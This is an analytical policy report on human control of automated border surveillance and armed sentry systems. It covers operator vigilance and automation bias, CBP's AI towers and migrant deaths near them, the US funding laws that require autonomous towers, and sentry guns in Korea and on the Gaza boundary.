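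The cadets' result is encouraging, but they had averaged 77 percent in practice, while the comparison group had averaged only 52 percent, hardly better than chance. Many people in the comparison group therefore had good reason to follow the algorithm, and the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. A statistical adjustment may not entirely remove the effect of this difference.

Kahn and colleagues could not test what people do when the machine gives no advice, which is the usual situation on a border. If no alerts appear, the supervisor may assume the valley is empty, even if attackers have disabled the sensors, as Hamas did along the Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023.

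Wrong prompts from AI also lead doctors in radiology and pathology to reverse diagnoses they had got right, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical review of October 2026. The review warns that language models could make this worse, because a fluent explanation saves the reader the effort of thinking of another one. Similarly, a guard might look less closely at a picture that a border system had labelled "two men, probably smugglers, heading for the road" than at an unlabelled one.

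### Coming back to a situation cold

Someone who has watched a machine work for three hours may also lose track of what it is doing. The engineer Mica Endsley studies this as a loss of *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is there, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. Her review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about the situation, and are less able to take over, as the automation becomes more reliable.

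In a classic experiment on a navigation task, human operators took over from an expert system when it failed. Operators with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who kept more control over the task lost less awareness, so the problem seems to come from passivity as well as tiredness. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* cites another experiment in which software either planned a route or followed one the operator had planned. People performed better with the automatic route but knew less about what was going on.

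*Human control of AI systems* gives the examples of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of the Air France flight from Rio to Paris in 2009. In both, the operators could not work out what had gone wrong in time to fix it.

A border supervisor faces a milder version of this problem whenever a robot alerts her. If she sees a man shouting at the camera, she needs to know where the robot is, whether agents are nearby, and whether the robot has just detected him or has been following him for an hour before she can decide what to do. In the earlier illustration of a drone flying towards a border post, the supervisor had 14 seconds to spare. If a long quiet spell added 15 seconds to the time she needed to orient herself, her veto would come too late.

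### A day of alerts

A border is hard to watch because nearly everything that moves there is harmless. Suppose that 10,000 moving objects pass a set of towers in a day and that 20 of them are people. Suppose also that the software flags 95 percent of the people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. Such software would be good by most standards.

Suppose a detection system assesses 10,000 objects a day, 20 of them people. It flags 19 of the people and 5 percent of the other objects, or 499 cattle, deer and swaying bushes. Fewer than 4 percent of the 518 alerts are real. An operator who takes 50 seconds over each alert will spend about seven hours a day on them, nearly all of it dismissing false alarms.

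Inattention seems to be a common problem with automated alarms. Analysts who defend computer networks also work through long queues of alerts, most of them false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. At a border, opponents can exploit this inattention. Smugglers could drive goats past a tower every night for a week, then cross on the eighth night, when supervisors expect another false alarm.

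The operator may respond by only glancing at each alert. If she wrongly dismisses 30 percent of the real ones, the patrol learns of about 13 people a day instead of 19. Her superiors may not know, since missed crossings go unreported. Her record will also look excellent, because even someone who dismisses every alert without looking is right 96 percent of the time.

The agency can also raise the threshold so that the software flags only detections with higher confidence scores. The table shows three possible settings, again with invented numbers.

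| Setting | People flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | People the operator never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 19 | 499 | 3.7% | 1 |
| Middle | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| High threshold | 16 | 50 | 24% | 4 |

Raising the threshold can be reasonable. At the high setting, the operator gets 66 alerts a day, and about a quarter of them are real. If she therefore dismisses only 10 percent of the real ones, the patrol learns of about 14 people a day, slightly more than before, and she spends less than an hour on the alerts.

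The harm falls on the four people she never sees, who are probably not a random sample. Software tends to give its lowest confidence scores to people who look unlike its training images, such as a child, someone crawling, or someone who has collapsed in the heat. At times and places where a missed person could die, the agency should probably keep the threshold low and pay for the extra staff.

### Remedies, and how well they work

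Good evidence supports shorter watches, and they are easy to arrange. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, although managers try this most often. An agency could rotate its operators between screens and other work every half hour, with a few minutes' overlap so that the incoming operator can learn what is happening before taking over.

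The timing of breaks could also depend on the supervisor's condition. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, published in May 2026, reports that eye movements differ between people who have disengaged from a task and people who are only less vigilant. An eye tracker might therefore show when a supervisor needs a break, if supervisors accept such close monitoring.

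A rested operator will still miss rare targets, and most attempts to prevent this have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers made people wait before answering, showed each half of the image in turn, and used eye trackers to point out areas people had not looked at. None of these narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common targets. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people to pick whatever most resembled a target removed the gap, but it produces a false alarm on every empty image. When researchers then asked people whether their pick was really a target, the gap returned.

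**Planted test targets** work better. Airports in many countries already use them. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener when she has spotted it. Becker and colleagues mixed similar tests into a search for letters. In one of their experiments, with 32 students, the share of real targets found rose from 68 to about 76 percent. The tests seem to help mainly by making targets feel more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback can also reduce misses, but guards would be unlikely to trust an agency that had given it to them.

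When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two kinds of target, people became no better at finding the other. A border agency that planted only pictures of walking men would not make its operators better at spotting a crawling child. It would have to plant every kind of person it wanted them to spot, and it could not do this for kinds it had not thought of.

Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms did rise when Wolfe's group showed people bursts of frequent targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people check each image.

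Planted targets could be dangerous with an armed system, because a guard who suspects that a proposal to fire is only a test may approve it too lightly. Agencies should keep such tests in simulators, or at least make it physically impossible for the system to fire during them.

**Displayed uncertainty** means telling the operator how far to trust the machine. In the West Point experiment, some recommendations came with a note that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others with a note that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases with the first note and 4.6 percent with the second, counting advice from both AI and humans. Among the public the difference was negligible, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. People may therefore need training to use such information. The notes also described the adviser in general, while a border operator needs to know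 how likely a particular detection is to be correct.

**Recording a judgement first** should make operators less easily swayed by the machine's advice. In both aircraft experiments, participants had to answer before they saw any advice. Members of the public still adopted the AI's wrong answer nearly a fifth of the time in the easier rounds. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments do not show how much the precaution helps, but it clearly does not remove the bias.

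It is also awkward to apply on a border, because the operator already knows from an alert that the software has classified something as a person. The agency could mix in clips that the software had dismissed and hide the label until the operator had answered. This would make her judgement more independent, but it would rarely catch the software's misses. In the example above, at the low threshold, the software dismisses 9,482 objects a day, one of which is a person. If the operator saw 100 of them at random each day, she would come across a missed person about once every three months. She would probably find missed people much more often if she saw the 100 that were hardest for the software to classify.

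**Explanations** help less reliably than their popularity suggests. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that complacency is more likely when people get no explanation of a machine's behaviour. But Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, write that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people check the evidence for themselves. A box round the supposed rifle, with a button to enlarge it, would probably help a guard more than a paragraph on why the software classified it as a rifle.

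Training probably helps, though it is hard to say how much. The cadets had learned about both AI and military decisions, but they also differed from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training made the difference. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an older experiment in which people practised a detection task several hundred times, until it became automatic, and then performed steadily throughout a watch. People who trained with frequent signals also did better later, even when signals had become rare. But training does not eliminate complacency, which researchers have found in experts as well as novices.

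### Compared with what?

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people were missing things long before software arrived. Mackworth's airmen missed signals without any AI, and CBP itself has blamed long shifts in front of screens for missed crossings. People also reject good advice from machines. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

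The software also makes the operator's search easier by raising the share of real targets. In the example, a guard without software has to find 20 people among 10,000 moving objects, or 0.2 percent, which is close to the range where the game's players missed most of their targets. With the software, nearly 4 percent of the alerts she checks are people. If she would find half of the 20 people unaided but passes on 70 percent of the real alerts, the patrol learns of 10 people without the software and about 13 with it. The software alone would flag 19 people, but agents would also have to drive out to 499 false alarms. For finding people, the combination may well be the best of the three, even with a bored operator.

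Detection would improve further if the guard also kept watching for herself. If the software and operator together find about two thirds of the people, and the guard independently finds half, only about one person in six escapes both. But this calculation fails if the guard relaxes because she knows the towers are watching. An agency that counts on two independent checks has to make sure the guard keeps looking, though it will be tempted to move her to other work.

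A fair comparison of guards and software also has to consider which people each one misses. A tired guard misses people more or less at random, while software makes the same mistake every time. Smugglers can therefore learn what the software overlooks, and someone who has collapsed in an odd position may go undetected by every tower on the route.

An agency could compare systems by sending its own staff across the same stretch of border at random times, some walking, some crawling and some lying still, and counting how many each system found. It would need to run the test for weeks, since operators who know a trial is under way will be more alert. It should also count false alarms and the hours of work each result took.

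If such a test showed that a tower and its operator find more people than a guard with binoculars, that would be a good reason to buy the tower. The result would not support arming it, because the test would not measure how often the operator stops a wrong shot.

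## Surveillance without weapons: who gets noticed, followed and rescued

The towers and drones that CBP uses to watch the US–Mexico border are unarmed, but human control over them still matters. What the software classifies as a person, and how people respond to its alerts, determine whom agents pursue and whom they never look at. Most people who cross a border illegally hope to go unnoticed, but someone who has run out of water may die if agents miss them.

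### A death within range of three towers

José Morales Bernal crossed into southern New Mexico on April 8, 2024, the day before he would have turned 32. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, an MIT Technology Review investigation (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), reports that he walked through the desert that morning within range of three surveillance towers built by Anduril. Landfill workers spotted him before the Border Patrol did, according to a summary of the investigation, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). He died 360 feet from the nearest tower, and an autopsy attributed his death to environmental exposure.

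Distance can hardly explain this, since manufacturers advertise ranges of several miles. The Marshall Project (2026) describes one autonomous tower in Texas as a pole perhaps 30 feet high that collects long-range video and has thermal and infrared sensors. If the tower nearest to Morales was working, it should have detected him, classified him as a person and raised an alert. An operator should then have checked the image and asked agents to go to him. If he slowed down or collapsed, someone should have called for medical help.

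It is not publicly known which of these steps failed. Current and former agents and officials told the investigators that software had classified groups of people as cattle and that too few colleagues were available to respond to alerts. The investigators also found broken towers. Each of these failures leaves a person in the desert without help, but they need different remedies.

| What fails | Who could have prevented it | What a reviewer would need |
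|---|---|---|
| The tower is broken | Whoever sets the order of repairs | A record of when each tower was working |
| The software misses the person or classifies him as an animal | Testers and engineers, since no alert reaches an operator | The original video, if the tower kept it |
| The operator misses or dismisses the alert | The operator, or whoever sets the workload | A record of the alert and the response |
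| The operator confirms the alert, but nobody goes | The commander who assigns agents | A record of the request and who was free |

If the software mistook Morales for a cow, no human was in the loop when it mattered. If an operator saw him but had nobody to send, a human was in the loop but couldn't help him. An agency would save few lives by hiring more agents after the first kind of failure or buying better software after the second.

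CBP is poorly placed to tell the two apart. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that the agency has no requirement or process for investigating a death as a possible surveillance failure. The agency typically deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. Some bodies near the towers lay unnoticed for weeks or months, and by then the footage would normally be gone.

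*She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) describes the death of Graciela Gómez Hernández, who was 30 when she crossed from Tijuana on September 14, 2025, and was lost within a couple of hours. That afternoon she messaged her family that she could not go on. According to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), a General Dynamics tower stood one mile from where she died, and an Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away behind a hill. The Border Patrol did not answer questions about whether the tower in view was working. The authorities collected her remains about two weeks after her last message, and a review opened on the day they did so could still have preserved the footage.

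### What the wider numbers support

The investigators compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 of the deaths, roughly a quarter, occurred within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 were within range of Anduril towers built since 2021. Most were outside the towers' blind spots. Near San Diego, Times of San Diego counted at least 138 sets of remains within range over four years. MIT Technology Review's terrain analysis suggested that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of those places.

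These counts are probably too low. CBP publishes no full map of its towers, and Texas has no central public record of migrant deaths. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) describes requests for records from sheriffs in 17 Texas counties. Fourteen counties supplied usable records, but some were incomplete. The investigators also had to estimate when CBP installed each tower.

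Even a perfect count of deaths near towers would not show whether towers make crossing more or less dangerous, because CBP has reason to build them where many people cross. Suppose 10,000 people cross within range of a tower and 20 die, while 1,000 cross out of range and 10 die. Twice as many people die near the tower, but the risk there is a fifth as high. A fair comparison would need the number of people who crossed in each area and how many of them agents rescued after an alert. The investigation supports the narrower conclusion that more than 1,000 people died in places the government had the equipment to watch.

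Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that a death near a tower does not mean the tower missed anyone. The second point is correct, because the tower may have raised an alert that nobody answered. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said that the towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. Beckham said the agency evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. Neither reply explains what happened to Morales, and each leaves open the possibility that the failure was the other organisation's.

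Towers may also contribute to deaths beyond their range. Coda Story cites a 2019 peer-reviewed study by researchers at the University of Arizona and Earlham College, which found that surveillance in southern Arizona pushed migrants onto more dangerous desert routes. According to The Conversation, research on where remains are found supports this finding. It reports an average of 359 recorded deaths a year in the southwestern borderlands from 1998 to 2021. The officials who choose where to build towers and station rescuers have control over this harm. Operators cannot prevent it by answering alerts faster, because people who go around the towers never appear on their screens.

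### What the law requires of a tower, and of people

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology and related work. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025). CBP may not use this money to buy or deploy towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has "tested and accepted" them as able to deliver autonomous capabilities.

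The act defines an autonomous system as one whose AI or similar software is meant to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track" people and objects as they move. The system must be able to make "operational adjustments" as a result, "without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control".

The act uses the word "can" for those adjustments, so the machine must be capable of working without continuous human command, but CBP does not have to use it that way. The agency could comply with an operator watching every feed or with nobody in the control room. The act does not require anyone to look at an alert, set a time limit for answering one, limit how many towers an operator may supervise, or require a record of what people did with each alert.

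The condition rules out one kind of human control. A tower designed to wait for a person's approval before following anyone would not qualify, because it could not adjust without that person. The act still lets CBP require approval before agents or a drone set off. It does not define "operational adjustments", which surely include turning a camera and might include launching a drone.

The act uses the word "accurately" to describe how the towers must perform but sets no numerical standard. CBP buys the towers and also decides whether they pass, and the act does not require it to test them on children, people who are crawling or people who have collapsed.

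Congress may have had a sensible purpose, since a conventional camera is of little use if nobody watches it and DHS has long lacked the staff to watch. A spending clause also doesn't have to contain a full set of operating rules, because an agency can write its own. But CBP's own measures also don't show whether anyone answers the alerts. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) lists the programme's three main performance requirements as detection, availability and data transmission. Existing towers have met all three. Congress could have closed the gap by also withholding the money until CBP had shown that it had enough people to respond to each new tower.

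Congress repeated the condition a year later in the Secure America Act, signed in June 2026, which put $3.45 billion into a CBP account for technology, screening and security. According to Identity Week, which drew on an analysis by a trade association, the International Biometrics and Identity Association, Section 207 again bars spending on towers along the same two borders unless CBP has tested and accepted them as autonomous. The definition it describes is again based on working without active human command.

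Both acts restrict particular funds on particular borders, so MIT Technology Review slightly overstates the law when it says that all the planned towers must now have AI. In practice, though, a manufacturer would be unwise to offer towers without it.

### How many companies qualify

According to The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril*, a CBP spokesperson confirmed in July 2025 that Anduril was then the only approved vendor under the new law. By the second half of April 2026, CBP commissioner Rodney Scott was telling lawmakers that four vendors had passed the autonomy test and that a second round was due in a month or two. Scott also said that outside validators and agents take part in the tests, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*.

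The trade association's analysis of June 29, 2026 still called Anduril the sole holder of the certification. Scott's statement is better evidence because he runs the agency that does the testing, but he and the association may be referring to different steps. The act requires CBP to test and accept a tower, and a company could pass the test before CBP formally accepted its product. Most likely, Anduril had the market to itself in mid-2025 and three more companies had passed the test by April 2026. It is unclear whether CBP had formally accepted all three companies' towers by the end of June.

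Having more manufacturers should increase competition on price, and perhaps on how well the towers detect people. It would not give companies a reason to compete on what operators can see or how easily operators can correct the software, unless CBP started testing for those things.

### 803 towers now, 2,300 planned

Published figures for the size of the network differ, mainly because they describe different dates.

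| Towers | What the figure describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 803 | Towers already in the field | GAO |
| 830 | The same towers, probably with two digits swapped | GAO, once; repeated by EFF |
| 890 | The network planned for fiscal 2027, including 95 towers still to be built | White House budget proposal, in FedScoop |
| 2,300 | The full network, due by March 2034 | GAO |

Gullo (2026), in *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders*, written for EFF, gives the current number of towers as 830. That figure appears once in the GAO report, but 803 appears twice, and adding the report's 1,497 new towers gives its total of 2,300 only if the current number is 803.

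The budget figure implies 795 existing towers, eight fewer than GAO's count, which could reflect a different date or a few retired towers. The budget figure is a one-year target, so it does not conflict with the longer-term plan for 2,300. It does suggest that the plan is ambitious, because going from 890 towers in autumn 2027 to 2,300 in March 2034 would mean adding more than 200 a year, over twice the 95 in the budget.

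The money also comes from separate sources. The budget proposes $96.6 million for the programme, while CBP officials expect about $1 billion from the 2025 act to build new towers and upgrade old ones. They told GAO that maintaining the towers would require more operating funds than they had planned.

GAO reports that the 1,497 new towers will be in coastal and maritime areas. The funding condition mentions only the southwest and northern borders, so it may not apply to many of them, but CBP plans to make them autonomous regardless.

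Until recently, CBP planned for a notional 350 towers. DHS has not approved formal cost, schedule and performance goals for the programme since creating it in 2022. In October 2025 the department dissolved the office that oversaw its largest purchases, though officials said they had restored at least part of it by May 2026. Human control in planning needs someone with the authority to ask whether the network should grow sixfold from the notional 350 towers, and for some months it was unclear who had that authority.

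### Who watches the feeds

CBP employs Law Enforcement Information Systems Specialists to monitor its surveillance technology, including video from camera towers. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (February 2026) reported that the agency was short of these specialists along the border with Canada. From fiscal 2019 to 2024, CBP deployed more surveillance technology there while the share of specialist posts it had filled declined. That share was below target, and CBP had no plan with strategies for closing the gap. DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to develop one.

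The number of agents on the northern border also fell during those years, while the number of people they apprehended more than tripled. CBP was therefore adding sensors when it had fewer people to watch the screens and go out in response.

This audit did not cover the border with Mexico, where most of the reported deaths near towers occurred. Agents there described a similar shortage, saying they were too stretched to answer alerts, but their accounts are weaker evidence than an audit.

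To keep today's ratio of staff to towers, CBP would need nearly three times as many people to answer alerts from 2,300 towers. It might need fewer if better software raises fewer false alarms or if crossings fall. The Border Patrol made 98,708 apprehensions on the southwest border in fiscal 2026, or about 270 a day, according to Rahman. With so few people crossing, agents have more time for each one. But most towers will go for days without detecting anyone, and operators are worse at noticing what they rarely see.

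Adding towers without adding operators can make an agency less able to help people. In the earlier example of an alert queue, each extra tower lengthened the wait for every alert, so a new tower in a quiet valley could delay the response to someone collapsing in a busy one.

### Drones that launch on an alert

People now decide what a tower has detected and whether to respond. In its November 2026 procurement records, the Border Patrol explored docked drones that the alert itself could launch within minutes. A drone's software could pick out people, vehicles and suspected contraband, and point its cameras at them before alerting agents. The proposal is still market research, though the agency may invite some companies to give demonstrations.

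If drones launched automatically, no person would first decide whether an alert deserved any response. Agents would still decide whether to drive out and whom to arrest, but by then a drone might have been following someone for several minutes because software had classified a shape as a person. That person could be a rancher or a birdwatcher, and would have no way of knowing that nobody had yet looked at the image.

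With few drones, software could also end up choosing which people a drone goes to. Suppose one drone serves an area with three alerts an hour at random times, and each flight and recharge takes an hour. Three alerts in four will arrive while the drone is unavailable. The agency must decide whether the drone should finish its current flight or leave for a more promising alert, and what makes an alert promising. If the rule favours large groups on the move, the drone will tend to leave behind someone sitting alone under a bush, who may be the person most in need of help. A human has to write that rule, and a commander should be able to see who has been passed over because of it.

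Automatic launch also has an advantage when no operator is free. A tower alert currently leads to nothing in that case, but a drone would at least provide a closer picture. If a tower detected Morales and nobody had time to look, a drone overhead might have made his condition hard to miss. It would not have helped if no agent was free to go, or if the software failed to detect him, because there would have been no alert to launch it.

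The Verge reported that in 2015 the DHS inspector general concluded drone surveillance had helped in fewer than 2 percent of CBP's apprehensions. That evidence is dated, and small drones that take off close to an alert might do much better than the older drones it covers.

An alert should be able to launch the drone, but a human operator should have to approve any tracking after the first look. If no operator responds within a few minutes, the drone should return to base, unless the person it is watching has stopped moving. In that case, it should stay overhead and call a rescue team unless an operator cancels the call.

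### Does automation free agents to help?

CBP mainly argues that machines should watch the border so that agents can act. Its officials call the technology a "force multiplier" because cameras and drones can alert agents to a person or vehicle and help them judge the threat, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Border authorities also say they need the technology to find and save migrants, whose deaths they blame on smugglers, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*.

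This argument has force, because no agency could station guards along every remote valley, and someone lost there has a better chance of being found if a camera covers the area. Automation may also have helped keep older towers running. According to an internal memo from October 2024, 30 percent of them were broken. CBP officials have since told GAO that availability has improved, partly because of spare parts and partly because of the new radars, cameras and power equipment that CBP installed to make the towers autonomous.

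But the argument holds only if CBP uses the freed time to answer alerts, including those about people who need help. Bryce Peterson of No More Deaths, an aid group, said that people in need of rescue "are not a priority". CBP might fairly dispute this, since his organisation campaigns on the issue, but the agency publishes little that would settle the matter. In 2017 GAO found that CBP's data on when technology had led to an apprehension were inaccurate and unreliable, and agents told MIT Technology Review that recording this was still a low priority. RAND concluded in 2020 that the outcomes that would indicate a tower's success "are not directly observable".

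CBP could record the time of each alert, when a person first looked at it, when anyone set off, and what they found. Comparing those times before and after a new tower was installed would show whether automation had brought help sooner. The agency could also check each recorded death against its map of towers, as the investigators recommend. Sources told them that CBP has never done such an audit, though it has been able to since at least 2015.

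### Privacy, and whom the software sees

People who live near the border are on camera whether or not they cross it. *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes an open house at the Border Patrol station in Marfa, Texas, 60 miles from the Rio Grande. An agent showed off a new camera by zooming in on the neighbourhood beyond the fence, and Rosenthal saw her own house on the screen. The agent assured her that the Border Patrol did not generally look into people's homes, and a colleague added that they mainly used the camera in remote areas.

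In this case a person pointed the camera at the house. Human control does not by itself protect privacy, and software that ignored everything except movement near the border might intrude less than a bored agent steering the camera by hand. Control at the planning stage would protect residents, for example by blocking the camera's view of homes and recording every manual zoom. According to The Intercept, GAO reported in 2024 that CBP's tower programme had failed to address the six main privacy protections it was supposed to have. One was that DHS should collect only personal information that is relevant and necessary to its purpose. Dave Maass of EFF told The Intercept that the 2025 act would probably lead to more towers in public parks and more AI monitoring of daily life in border neighbourhoods.

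Residents also have few ways to find out what a tower has recorded. Rosenthal describes how the artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales photographs the towers and then requests any images they have taken of him. In one request, he gave a tower's exact coordinates and a three-hour period on June 26, 2024, when he was standing nearby. If CBP deletes footage after the usual 30 days, anyone requesting it has to act quickly.

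Towers classify shapes and movement and, according to Anduril, do not recognise faces. The criticism, noted by The Verge, that facial recognition is inaccurate, especially for people who aren't white, therefore does not apply directly to them. A tower's errors are more likely to depend on a person's size, posture, clothing or load, and on how warm the ground behind them is. Someone with a large backpack, for example, may look more suspicious than they are. CBP does not publish error rates for different kinds of people, so nobody outside the agency and its suppliers can measure any such bias. CBP should require these rates as part of the autonomy test.

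Residents have good reason to want CBP to delete footage quickly, but the family of someone who died near a tower may need it months later. The agency could meet much of both demands by deleting ordinary video after 30 days but keeping a basic record of each detection for several years: the time and place, what the software classified it as, who looked at it and what they did. These records would contain no pictures of anyone's home, and after a death like Morales's, they could show whether the tower had raised an alert and whether anyone had answered.

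## Armed border systems and robot-held front lines

The towers on the US–Mexico border have no guns, so their worst failures leave people without help. Armies have put guns on posts and robots around Korea's demilitarised zone, on the edge of Gaza and in Ukraine, where a mistake can kill someone within seconds. A setting often determines whether a person has to approve each shot.

DODAAM, a South Korean arms maker, designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to detect, question, warn and shoot people without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace-research institute SIPRI, the company then gave the gun three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the operator must type a password to unlock the gun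 and then fire it by hand.

A machine's *capability* is what it can do, and its *permissions* are what its owners allow it to do. For example, a gun that can fire by itself may be set to require a password first. Debates about armed border systems often confuse the two, partly because sales brochures describe a gun's capability, while its permissions are in settings and orders that outsiders rarely see.

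### Korea's sentry guns

The demilitarised zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is about 248 km long and 4 km wide. The border itself, the Military Demarcation Line, runs through it. South Korean firms developed two sentry guns for this zone, and people have argued for nearly twenty years about whether the older one, Samsung's SGR-A1, can fire on its own.

The SGR-A1 uses cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software to find people up to two miles away by day. It can issue a spoken warning, recognise a gesture of surrender and hit someone 800 metres away with a machine gun. These details come from *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay defending such weapons. Velez-Green attributes the claim that the gun has an autonomous mode to a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets. He also quotes the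 head of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from "should" that the robot could make the decision.

One word is weak evidence that Samsung's robots have an autonomous mode. Samsung told reporters that a person must turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". SIPRI likewise describes a gun that can only alert an operator, who then takes over. Velez-Green acknowledges that nobody outside can be sure, but argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could risk admitting to an autonomous mode. If he is right, their denials are unreliable, but that is not evidence that the mode exists.

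The dispute probably matters less than it seems. A gun that can find a person, follow them, aim and receive a fire command over a cable already has nearly everything it needs to shoot by itself. Engineers might only have to let the software send the fire command instead of the operator, though how hard this would be depends on how they wired the trigger.

Sources also disagree about whether the SGR-A1 was ever placed in the DMZ. SIPRI writes that South Korea never fielded either gun there, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. Velez-Green cites reports that the army tested the SGR-A1 in the zone in 2010 and that several were in operation. Army Technology placed the trial at a guard post "on the southern side" of the DMZ, which could mean inside its southern half or just below it. SIPRI's reason is weak, since both Koreas have long kept armed guard posts inside the zone,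 but its conclusion may still be right. By 2017 SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as retired.

Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" in the robot's specification and gives its range for detecting people as 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. DODAAM has reportedly sold the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to protect air bases and other sites.

The evidence about whether the guns need human permission to fire is much thinner. DODAAM said that all its users had chosen the mode that requires an operator to enter a password and fire manually. SIPRI took this from a 2015 BBC article, so it is an old statement by a seller that does not control its customers' guns. StrategyPage (2020), a military-affairs website and not a strong source, adds that the company can change most of the safety features at a customer's request. It mentions a few incidents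 in which people entered areas guarded by exported guns, and says it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone automatically.

### Guard posts without guards

South Korea's current plans to replace guards focus more on surveillance than on automatic fire. The defence ministry wants to cut troops at guard posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The country has fewer young men than it used to, and its active forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025.

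If soldiers were spread evenly along the border, the planned cut would leave about 24 per kilometre instead of 89, and only some of them would be on duty at any time. The army also wants permanent border units. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports that front-line brigades now take turns at guard duty and that the first dedicated units will start work on 1 October 2027. Permanent units could improve human control, because operators who stay on one stretch learn where the deer cross and which camera is unreliable, but they would also have to watch the same quiet screens for much longer.

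A March 2026 plan to rebuild one guard post shows what future border defences may look like. No soldiers would live there in peacetime, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. A tower would keep watch around the clock with cameras, laser sensors and radar that can detect people through foliage. If it detected enemy movement, the post would respond with remote-controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns. The army expects to finish the post in 2029.

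"Remote-controlled" implies that a person fires the guns, but it doesn't specify how many guns that person handles or how sure they must be before firing. Operating the guns from a distance also removes some of the choices a guard at the post would have. A soldier on the spot can shout, take cover, walk closer or lead someone away. An operator in a distant control room can speak through a loudspeaker, wait for a patrol or shoot, so even with a person in the loop, there are few good options when no patrol is nearby.

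South Korea may next deploy mobile robots in the DMZ. A North Korean land mine injured three South Korean soldiers there on 21 September 2026, and the army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, then proposed using robots and drones for dangerous work in the zone. According to *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026), the authorities are studying how to do this safely because a machine could accidentally cross the demarcation line. North Korea might mistake a stray robot for an attack, especially if it were armed. Robots used for mine clearance and reconnaissance have little need for guns, and leaving them unarmed would avoid much of that danger.

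### The Gaza boundary on 7 October 2023

Israel was an early user of remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border. Rafael, an Israeli arms company, completed its Sentry Tech turret in 2007. The system alerts an operator when it detects a person. The operator then takes control, talks to the person through the turret's audio equipment and decides whether to fire. SIPRI's description of the system does not include an autonomous firing mode.

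In 2009 the army began using a patrol vehicle called the Guardium alongside the guns. Its developer advertised that it could "autonomously react to unscheduled events" under rules programmed for the site, and an advanced version could carry lethal weapons. According to Leicester (2024), in a paper for Finabel, a centre that promotes cooperation among European armies, in practice it mostly drove alongside soldiers to spot threats earlier. A person also does the shooting on the army's newer Jaguar. The limits on what machines could do on this border were therefore fairly strict.

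The remote gun stations on Israel's barrier with Gaza did not protect the people behind it on 7 October 2023. Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns, cameras and communications masts, and its fighters broke through the barrier in dozens of places. They also overran the base at Nahal Oz, where young women soldiers watched the surveillance screens, and killed or abducted many of them. About 1,200 people died across the whole attack.

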